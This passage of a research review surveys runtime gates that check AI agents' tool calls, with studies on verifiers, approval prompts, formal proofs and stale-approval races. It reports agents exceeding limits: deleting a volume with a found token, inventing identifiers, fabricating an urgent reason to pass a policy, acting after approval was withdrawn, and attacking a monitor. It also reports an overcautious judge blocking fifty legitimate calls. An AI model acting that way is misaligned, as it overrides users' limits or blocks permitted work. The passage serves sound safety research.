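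### What the recordings lacked

Kekatos and colleagues counted how often the recordings contained the facts that rules about history need.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| Identifier of the object | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Identifier of the recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| Time of each call | None | None |
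| State before and after each call | None | None |

A rule such as "the approval must be less than an hour old" can only be tested on logs that record times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own. In one, MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export when the consent was 48 hours old. This confirms that MonPoly handles time limits correctly, but not that such rules would catch real attacks.

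A good test of approval rules would need both attacks and a user who can respond to the actions the agent proposes. AgentDojo has attacks, but each run has only one user message, at the start, so adding an approval field wouldn't help. In τ-bench, a simulated customer stays in the conversation, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain an explicit confirmation before the agent changes anything, but there are no labelled attacks.

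The researchers propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the tool, the action, the action's object, the time, the approval's identifier, the session, where the data came from and how far it can be trusted.

### Amazon's gateway and Cedar

Amazon's AgentCore gateway is already used commercially to check individual tool calls. Its basic rules are written in Cedar, and each policy either permits or forbids certain requests. The gateway allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. According to AWS, the gateway denies every request if there are no policies.

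These two principles make it easier for several teams to share a gateway. If the security team forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, no other team's "permit" policy can override this, whatever order the policies are in. However, an overly broad "forbid" policy can disable a service. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes one policy that permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another that forbids their refunds below $500, so the second blocks every refund the first was meant to permit. AWS's analysis detects such conflicts when someone attaches the policies to a gateway, and it rejects the change.

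The gateway also applies the policies when an agent requests the list of available tools, and leaves out any tool that the policies would always deny. This should make the model less likely to try those tools.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between requests, so evaluation always finishes and a program can translate the policies into formulas. AWS states that evaluation time grows in proportion to input size in common cases, but gives no measured latency.

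Cedar's developers also maintain a model of the language in Lean, with proofs that a request needs a "permit" to be allowed and that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". The engine that makes the decisions is a separate Rust program, which the developers test against the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs but haven't proved correct. Cedar skips any policy that causes an error, so a "forbid" policy that reads a missing field blocks nothing. Checking the policies against the tools' definitions beforehand, as AgentCore does, prevents most such errors.

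None of these proofs shows that a policy matches its author's intent. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states that refunds are limited to $500 or less, but its example policy tests whether the amount is below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

The proofs also don't show that the values in a request are correct. In another AWS example, a discount requires a platinum customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token, which the language model can't change, but the model itself fills in the number of items. If it enters 50 for a platinum customer's order of five, the request satisfies the policy, and only the discount tool can catch the mistake.

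Finally, plain Cedar always gives the same decision for identical requests. AWS presents this as an advantage, and it is one for a spending limit on a single payment. But in the five-call trace, the third and fourth calls are identical requests to delete volume A, and only the third has an unused approval. To allow the third and block the fourth, the gateway has to take earlier calls into account, which requires Dogwood's temporal conditions.

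## Deciding what happens after a call is blocked

When a gate blocks the deletion of a storage volume, the agent still has an unfinished task, and its next step depends partly on how the gate responds. A designer has five main options:

| Response | Main cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The task stays unfinished, perhaps halfway through a change | There are signs of an attack, or no permitted way to finish |
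| Return the reason and let the agent retry | Extra model calls; the agent may repeat the call or invent a missing fact | The agent can meet the missing condition itself |
| Substitute a permitted call | The new call may not be what the user wanted | One argument is wrong and the rules point to an acceptable value |
| Direct the agent to a verified alternative | Someone has to write and verify it in advance | The task follows a standard procedure, such as a refund |
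| Ask a person | Delay, and approvals given out of habit | The decision depends on wishes or facts that the gate can't check |

Stopping the run prevents the most harm but often leaves the most work unfinished. In Wang and colleagues' household tests, stopping risky runs prevented more violations than warning the agent did, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

The best response can differ between two violations of the same rule. Rule B permits deletion of the staging volume only if two checks have reported "staging" and none has reported "production". If the only report so far is one "staging", the gate can return a message that a second is needed, and the agent can run another check. If a check has reported "production", nothing the agent does can make the deletion permissible, so the gate should refer the case to an operator.

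In the first case, the gate could also run the missing check itself, which is harmless because a check changes nothing. Substituting a different deletion would be dangerous, because a search for the nearest permitted call might swap in the identifier of another volume that has an unused approval. The gate would then delete a volume the agent hadn't chosen.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested substitution on recorded customer-service runs. Its gate checks calls against rules written in Lean. After a denial, a search tries changes to the arguments from a list meant to preserve the user's intent, looking for a version it can prove the rules permit. Argument values caused 252 of the 1,613 denials, and the search found a permitted version for 88 of these, in a median of 2 ms. Most of the 88 sent a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that the company's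 rules permit that refund, but a customer who asked for the money elsewhere may not want it. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so the test doesn't show whether the substitutes would have helped.

A gate could offer the agent a verified alternative by pointing it to one of Soteria's proved sub-plans. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instead has a language model follow each request through a workflow graph and write a remedy when the request gets stuck. Nothing proves that the remedy is permitted, so a formal gate would still have to check the resulting call.

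### The Verifier Tax

The best-known evidence that blocking may not be enough comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, once in each of three set-ups. In the simplest, the model called tools directly. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and then acted as a verifier that approved or rejected the proposed call. One verifier had the company's policy rules in its prompt, and the other had only general instructions.

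After a rejection, the model could revise its call, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected the third attempt, the call ran anyway. This setup therefore tests a language model that checks itself but cannot permanently block a call.

A task counts as a success if it ends with the correct data in the database, even if the agent broke a rule on the way. The unsafe success rate is this success rate minus the safe success rate. The table leaves out the general verifier's success rates, which were similar.

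| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, policy verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, general verifier | Safe success, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

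Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, while safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and adding one didn't lower it in any setting, so blocking doesn't explain the low rates.

The 94% figure is for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, where nearly every successful run still contained a violation. Both results can be true only if the verifier and the later audit counted different things as violations. The most common violation in the audit was an identifier the agent had made up. Under its printed instructions, the verifier was to approve every customer lookup, so it could let invented details through. Sah and colleagues propose a deterministic check that each identifier appeared earlier in the run.

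The recovery rate is the share of runs with at least one intervention that succeeded. Reported rates range from 21% down to almost zero, though the lowest figure for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is based on only three safety rejections. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. These rates include unsafe successes, and the two groups may have had different tasks, but the small gap suggests that the agents mostly failed for reasons other than the rejections. Runs with both a rejection and a tool error succeeded only 7.7% of the time.

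More retries would hardly have helped. Over 95% of rejections were followed by a call that the verifier accepted. In the 28 runs that reached the three-attempt limit, the reason for rejection was the same each time.

The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. The setups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly for planning. A deterministic gate would avoid most of this extra computation because it adds model calls only when the agent has to retry.

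### Models, guidance or scoring

Agents under Agent-C and Soteria generally completed more tasks than agents without a gate. To test how much the gate's message matters, Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on 278 τ²-bench tasks under three conditions. In one, the gate returned only a notice that the call hadn't run. In another, it also returned the rule the call had broken and a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

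| | No gate | Bare denial | Denial with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out with the requirement met | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

When a denial included reasons, agents repeated blocked calls less often and recovered more often than after a bare denial. The bare denial significantly lowered task completion (*p* = 0.007). Completion fell less when reasons were given, but neither that drop (*p* = 0.21) nor the difference between the two messages (*p* = 0.13) was statistically significant.

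Many denied actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, should never happen, so a recovery rate of 9.1% is less poor than it looks. A better measure would exclude denials that leave the agent no permitted way forward.

Guidance therefore explains only a small part of the contrast with *The Verifier Tax*. The agents' completion rates differed more. Even the smallest Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, completed 48.9% of its tasks without a gate, while the two larger models in *The Verifier Tax* completed between 5% and 29%. Model size can't account for this gap, so the tasks, prompts and tool-call formats probably matter.

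The definition of a violation also matters. Sah and colleagues counted any invented identifier, even in a lookup. Sankar and colleagues counted forbidden calls that had changed data. They found at least 33 in 28 of 1,390 runs without a gate, so about 2% of those runs were unsafe by this measure. The very low safe success in *The Verifier Tax* therefore probably reflects weak agents and strict scoring more than any harm from blocking.

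### Naming a permitted next call

MENTOR, the gate by Anand and colleagues, goes beyond giving a reason for a block by suggesting a specific call that the rules permit. In one test, a user asks for a business-class seat on a short flight, which the company allows only for urgent business. The researchers' AgentSpec rules blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five of those runs the agent booked no flight. MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy.

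This test also shows a risk in telling agents why a call failed. When the booking tool's own error message mentioned the exception for urgent business, agents without a gate often claimed an urgent reason that the user hadn't given. A gate that names a missing condition should therefore check that condition against the user's request or another trusted record, as MENTOR does.

The reason given for a block also has to be correct. In one run, DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls, blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups. It repeatedly cited a missing confirmation that the manual didn't require for those calls.

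Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR with two commercial models on MANTRA, a benchmark the same four authors had created. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that succeed in all five runs, without and with MENTOR.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
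| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

All eight figures improved, although each is based on only 43 to 57 tasks and has a standard error of about 5 to 8 points. The benchmark scores compliance with the same manuals that MENTOR enforces, which favours MENTOR. MENTOR also requires a correct translation of the manual, and it isn't suitable for agents that have to talk to people during the task.

More guidance can make an agent perform worse. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) compared messages sent to agents after tool faults, such as a server refusing requests because it has received too many. In every case where the guided agent did worse than one given a neutral message, it called none of the six tools it still had available. The guidance included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. That instruction may have made the agents give up, but the test couldn't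 separate its effect from that of the rest of the message.

### A verifier with missing evidence

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested three responses in 2,160 runs of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on τ²-bench. Before the agent changed any data, a language model checked the evidence for the change. If it objected, the gate did one of the following:

- recorded the objection and let the change go ahead;
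- asked the agent to revise the call up to twice, then let the last version run;
- asked for the same revisions, then blocked the change and handed the case to a human.

Without a gate, agents made a change in 11.1% of runs where they should have made none (19.3% in the airline domain and 0.8% in retail). Even the strictest gate didn't reduce these rates significantly. In retail, it appeared to make GPT-4.1 worse at deciding whether to change data. With the gate, 17 runs went from right to wrong and only four went from wrong to right, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

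Im traced two of the retail failures to evidence that never reached the verifier. To save space, the software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order's status began at character 950, so the verifier kept rejecting a legitimate change because it had no proof that the order was still pending. In the other, the software had dropped the messages in which the customer proved their identity. About 59% of tool results in retail exceeded the limit, compared with 28% in airline. It is unknown how much of the overall result this explains, but rewording the rejection could not have helped when the software was cutting off the evidence the agent supplied.

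A different scoring method could have hidden the problem. A language model judging the transcripts passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark's own scoring failed. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 runs, and this judge missed all 11. A stronger judge with the policy document caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct.

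### What an approver needs to see

If the gate can't decide, it can refer the call to a person, who must be well informed to correct the agent's mistake. The prompt "Delete volume staging?" omits the most important fact, which is whether the name points to production. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command and not its effect on files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does.

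Some of the facts needed to judge a call lie in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless on its own.

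The researchers had 80 volunteers decide on such requests, half of them unsafe, with four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instruction and full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
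| The same facts, assembled into a consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact call, and states that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, with links to the log entries that support this. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from assembling them is uncertain (an adjusted 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

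For a deletion, the prompt should also show whether anyone can undo it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends. The approval should cover only what the person saw. In Sankar and colleagues' gate, a confirmation applies to one action with its exact arguments, and the agent can use it only once.

Harmless tasks can also fail when nobody is available to approve a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues also tested their gate on simulated attacks, in sessions that allowed reading but had no way to approve changes. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

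### Approval by habit

People who see many prompts may stop reading them. In 80 of the 290 file reports, the user had switched to automatic approval. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that after several refusals, the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended limit.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period. These results fit habituation, but the agents' code may also have improved. Reviewing code also takes longer than answering a prompt about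 a single call.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action individually, some relied on a model's review, and others first wrote standing rules with the options "allow", "ask" and "never".

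The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than individual approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause.

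A gate should therefore decide the calls its rules can settle and refer only the rest to a person. Hossain and colleagues' monitor makes this possible by returning "unknown" instead of "violation" when the log lacks the necessary evidence. In tests with two small models, a gate that blocked calls with either result reduced attack runs with unsafe effects from 110 to 13 out of 240. Completed harmless runs fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240. When part of the log was missing, though, blocking every "unknown" reduced completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending these cases to a person and stating which evidence is missing, but they haven't tested this.

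### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated nine main claims from their 38 studies with GRADE, a scheme from medicine for judging how far to trust evidence. Each claim starts at "High" and loses one level for each of these problems it has: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Seven claims ended at "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

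The claim about the verifier tax was downgraded three levels because its two main figures had no confidence intervals, the tests covered only simulated customer service, and no other study had repeated them. The review words the claim as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate). The original results don't support that wording, because the safe success rate was no lower with a verifier than without one.

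The claim that run-time enforcement achieves 100% conformance in narrow domains also received "Very Low". Only two claims reached "Moderate", and neither is about gates: that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark, and that language models usually write LTL formulas with valid syntax. Dantas and colleagues also rated the evidence leniently, since GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low".

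The review's main search ended in May 2026, before Im's study and the tests of LeanGuard and MENTOR appeared. By the review's criteria, the finding that agents recover more often when they receive a reason would also rate "Very Low", because it comes from a single study with one family of models and simulated customers. To raise such ratings, the review recommends that several laboratories independently run the same tasks, with larger task sets and tools closer to those in real use.

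## Making sure the gate sees every action and acts on current facts

A gate can block every forbidden call it receives and still fail to protect a volume if a deletion request reaches the hosting provider another way. Every attempt at a guarded operation must therefore pass through the gate, a property security engineers call complete mediation.

### Keeping the credentials in the gate

The most reliable way to achieve complete mediation is to control the credentials. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume with a token it found in a file. If only the gate holds a token that can delete volumes, the provider rejects deletion requests from anywhere else, and the operator doesn't have to foresee every route an agent might take. The agent gets a credential that works only with the gate.

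The operator also has to revoke older tokens, remove copies from files the agent can read, and find out which tools have their own credentials. The agent must not be able to change the gate's rules, code or log.

An "allow" decision doesn't establish that the evidence was true, that the action was carried out as approved, or that the agent had no other way to act, according to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes EBL-Core, a specification for the step between approving an action and carrying it out.

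In EBL-Core, each approval produces a grant for one fully specified action. The component that carries out the action rechecks the conditions and accepts the grant only once. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests presented the same grant at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. Such a grant would stop two simultaneous payments from sharing one approval. The test used an in-memory store and a harmless test effect, so it shows only that the design can work.

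### A proof for every action the model could choose

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the agent framework, the software that runs the agent loop. They assume that the framework offers the language model a fixed list of typed actions, each with a name and arguments of a known kind, such as "read" with a file path. The verifier Dafny treats the language model as a procedure that may return any action on the list. This is the free-choice approach again, with no probabilities assigned to the actions.

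The policy is a condition on each step, written Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′). Here *s* and *s*′ are the framework's states before and after the step, *a* is the model's action, and *e* is a boundary event, meaning whatever the framework does to the outside world in response. If the framework rejects an action, *e* is an event with no effect.

Dafny first proves that a simple abstract model of the framework satisfies the policy for every possible sequence of actions. It then proves that each step of a detailed model matches an abstract step with the same action and a corresponding event, and that the detailed step satisfies the policy if the abstract one does. Both models start in matching states, so every detailed run has an abstract counterpart, and every step of the detailed run therefore satisfies the policy.

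Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework with four kinds of action. The policy lets an agent read files only inside the workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. As stated, the tool rule doesn't restrict the arguments passed to a tool, so if the approved list includes a tool for deleting volumes, an agent could delete a production volume and still comply. The method can handle conditions on arguments if someone writes them.

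The guarantee extends to the real world only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed actions and appears in the model as an event, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The theorem doesn't cover direct access to files or the network, faults in the Python runtime, or weaknesses in the operating system. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage if the assumption fails.

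The actions on the list also have to be narrow because, as with Soteria's contracts, the proof can guarantee very little about an action that runs arbitrary shell commands.

### What a boundary can't check

A gate at this boundary can enforce a property if a program can decide whether it holds from the action, its arguments, the event and the recorded state. Moon and Varshney's examples of suitable targets include unauthorised network traffic, irreversible payments, destructive file operations and tampering with monitoring systems.

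Truthfulness and honesty fall outside this class. Suppose an agent emails a customer that their refund is on its way. The gate can check the recipient and whether the agent may send email, but deciding whether the sentence is true requires interpreting it. A designer could make the message match the record by replacing free text with a template that takes the refund's status from the database, but this works only for statements someone has anticipated.

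The experiments also revealed a weakness in the specifications. Language models wrote them for two small agents, and Dafny verified each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. One agent had a kind of effect that the specification template didn't include. When the model writing the specification had access to the agent's code, it left the nearest field in the template empty, so the safety condition on that field held vacuously and every automatic quality check passed. Moon and Varshney propose an extra check that each safety condition applies to at least one reachable state.

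The proof also does not cover the running program. Dafny compiles the verified code to Python, and the resulting program was tested with permitted and forbidden actions but not formally verified.

### What Tether proves about its policy engine

Shell commands are the hardest to capture in a list of typed actions, and Sistla and colleagues designed Tether for them. Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, so changes don't reach the real files. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and holds outgoing network requests in a proxy. It then converts this record into a sequence of abstract actions, such as "copy" or "upload". Tether applies the file changes only if the policy permits everything it observed, and otherwise discards them.

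Each file has a label for how sensitive it is. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, then copies the company's inventory into the report and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and denies the second because the copy gave the report the inventory's label.

Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of the policy engine in Lean, for any policy and any system of labels:

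- Adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's denial.
- No rule can override a policy that the author has marked as required.
- The order in which the author lists the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action changes neither the labels nor the agent's recorded privileges.

They also proved seven invariants for the 24-rule policy in their experiments. One is that secret data never reaches an outside host, however many steps the agent takes. A language model searched for the proofs, which doesn't weaken them because Lean rejects faulty proofs.

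All these theorems are about abstract actions. If the tracing software missed a copy, the engine would apply the correct rule to the file's outdated label. Sistla and colleagues therefore have to trust the operating system, the tracing software, the temporary file layer, the proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's compiler. Where the Lean definition is too slow to run directly, they suggest writing a separate program in a language such as Rust and testing it against the Lean version, as Cedar's developers do, although that program would be another unproved component.

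The researchers tested the translation by fuzzing, which means generating many random cases. Each is a chain of file operations whose correct labels are known in advance. The fuzzer carries out every step in a randomly chosen way and compares Tether's labels and verdict with the correct ones. In a separate test, an attacking agent tried to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the researchers fixed the gaps. With so few tasks and only one attacking model, the test can't rule out remaining gaps.

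The researchers then replayed recorded runs of coding agents and compared Tether with an implementation of auto mode, Claude Code's model-based judge.

| Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% (344 of 344) | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted code file is malicious. No formal monitor can make that judgement. Many other runs use databases or background processes, which Tether can block but not yet analyse. The researchers also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, which probably lowered the share of harmless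 runs it blocks.

### Cheaper proofs for ordinary code

The unproved parts of Tether are ordinary software, and until recently verifying such code took so much expert work that hardly anyone did it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a formal verification firm, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

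EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that the compiled code of 239 existing test programs finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover every input smaller than 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI") reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

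People couldn't write this many proofs by hand. In a contest to verify Rust's standard library, contributors wrote 725 checks for one verification tool and more than 50 proofs for another. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the growth in handwritten contracts levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library. The organisers then turned to automation.

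A parser that never crashes can still extract the wrong volume identifier from a request, so a gate also needs a proof that the parser always returns the identifier the provider will act on. According to OpenNET, Claude has produced at least one proof of this more demanding kind, showing that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

Tolmach and Klaus describe a case closer to agents, in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the company's toolkit for building agents. This produced 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order of events. Tolmach and Klaus point out that finding bugs this way doesn't prove that the remaining code is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove and modelling the system accurately.

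### A change between the check and the deletion

Even correct code can act on facts that are no longer true. Suppose the gate checks a request to delete the volume named "staging" and then forwards it to the hosting provider (the times and numbers are invented):

| Time | Event | "staging" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | An operator approves deleting "staging" | Volume 17, a scratch copy |
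| 14:00:20 | The agent proposes the deletion, and the gate allows it | Volume 17 |
| 14:00:21 | A colleague moves the name to another volume | Volume 42, production |
| 14:00:22 | The provider carries out the request | Volume 42 |

The gate's decision was correct at 14:00:20, but the request destroyed production data two seconds later. The approval and the request should both have used the identifier, 17, instead of the name.

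An identifier doesn't help if the operator withdraws the approval at 14:00:21. Volume 17 is still the same volume with the same contents, so every check on the volume succeeds, and the provider deletes it even though the operator no longer approves. This is the central case in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). Among fixed security reports for three agent products, the paper identifies five in which an approval stayed in effect after the facts behind it changed. In another 12, the approval never covered what the agent executed.

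As with Katoen's three processes, the fix is to make the check and the action a single step that nothing can interrupt. The component that deletes the volume must therefore check the conditions itself, at the moment of deletion. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorization.

The gate must check that a single approval is both valid and for the current version of the support ticket. Suppose someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 is still valid and approval 4 is for the current version, so a gate that checks the two conditions separately would let the change through even though no valid approval covers version 8.

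### When two services share the decision

Checking an approval and deleting a volume in a single step is hard when one service stores the approvals and another deletes the volumes. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation for one exact action, and the other service uses it up in the same step as the deletion.

If the operator withdraws the approval after the approval service issues the reservation, the reservation stays valid until it expires. With a lifetime of τ and clocks that are each off by at most ε, the action can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued. For a lifetime of 5 seconds and an error of 0.1 seconds, that is 5.2 seconds. An operator who needs withdrawals to take effect immediately has to make reservations revocable or coordinate the two services.

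Lean proofs cover the selection of approvals and the single use of reservations. They assume that every guarded action passes through the check and that the approval services are honest. They don't cover the Python programs that implement the design.

The agent can't be expected to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro ran agents through tasks in which an approval or another condition changed halfway, on services that didn't recheck it. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the action without valid authority in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change. When the service returned a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the action without valid authority in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. Two weaker models often went ahead despite the notices, in some cases because they had already sent the request.

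Ordinary benchmark scores don't reveal the problem either. When Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just before the agent changed an order in τ-bench, the official scoring still gave full credit, because it checks only the final database.

### How often a stale-state check blocks harmless calls

Most changes made since the agent last looked, such as a note added to the volume's description, don't affect whether its action is safe. A gate that refused to act after any change would therefore block safe actions. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of such caution in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. They ran 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, on a PostgreSQL database. Just before each write, a second program made a change that was either harmless or made the operation unsafe.

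| Check | Unsafe writes (share of all decisions) | Blocks (share of harmless changes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Safety conditions, in a separate step before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Authorisation in a separate service, the rest with the write | 9.1% | 0% |
| Nothing in the database has changed | 0% | 100% |
| The record's version is unchanged | 0% | 80% |
| The safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

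The last three checks run as part of the write. When the change always came between the check and the write, a separate check beforehand was no better than having no check. When changes came at random times, a separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. That rate may be acceptable for writing a calendar note, but not for deleting customer data.

The 80% follows from the test's design, in which four out of five harmless changes touched the record in question. In a busier test with random timing, a version check unnecessarily blocked 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts, depending on how many of the changes were harmless.

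Checking the safety conditions works only for conditions someone has written down, even though it looks ideal in the table. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the conditions didn't mention, such as an expired approval. The condition check missed all five every time, while the version check stopped three. For a rare and irreversible operation such as deleting a volume, a gate could use both checks, even though this would block some actions unnecessarily. For frequent operations, the version check alone may cause too many interruptions.

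Both checks missed the two dangers that were recorded outside the target's own record. In one, another program started using a file just before the agent deleted it. Adding the condition "no other program uses this file" to the deletion command didn't prevent this in any of the 100 trials in which the two operations overlapped, because the command could read the database as it was before the other program finished. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to acquire the same lock first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds to the typical deletion.

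The version number must come from the gate's own log of what the agent read. When the language model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because the models tested, which had at most 8 billion parameters, sometimes gave a wrong number that happened to match the record's version after the change. Larger models would probably copy the number more reliably, but a gate can easily store it and avoid the problem.

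Giving agents the reason for a block helped here as well. They retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when told only that the version had changed and given possibly outdated data, but in only 1.6% when given the current data and the name of the failed condition.

All this requires a service that accepts conditions along with the request. If a hosting provider's API accepts only an unconditional command such as "delete volume 17", the gate can check immediately before sending it, which shortens the gap between the check and the deletion but doesn't eliminate it. A delayed deletion that customers can undo, like the one Railway introduced, then becomes much more important.

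### Evidence an assessor should ask for

An assessor who has to judge a gate should ask its operator for:

- a list of every credential that can cause a guarded effect, who or what holds it, and test results showing that the provider refuses the agent's own credentials;
- the list of actions open to the agent, with the gate's response to an unknown action, a timeout or a crash of the gate itself;
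- the exact statement of each proof, its assumptions, the components it leaves out, and confirmation that the proof applies to the deployed version;
- results of fuzzing and attack tests for the unproved components, including how many cases the testers excluded and why;
- for each fact in a rule, its source, who can change it, and whether the gate checks it before the action or in the same step;
- tests in which an approval or a target changes between the check and the action, with separate counts of unsafe actions and unnecessary blocks.
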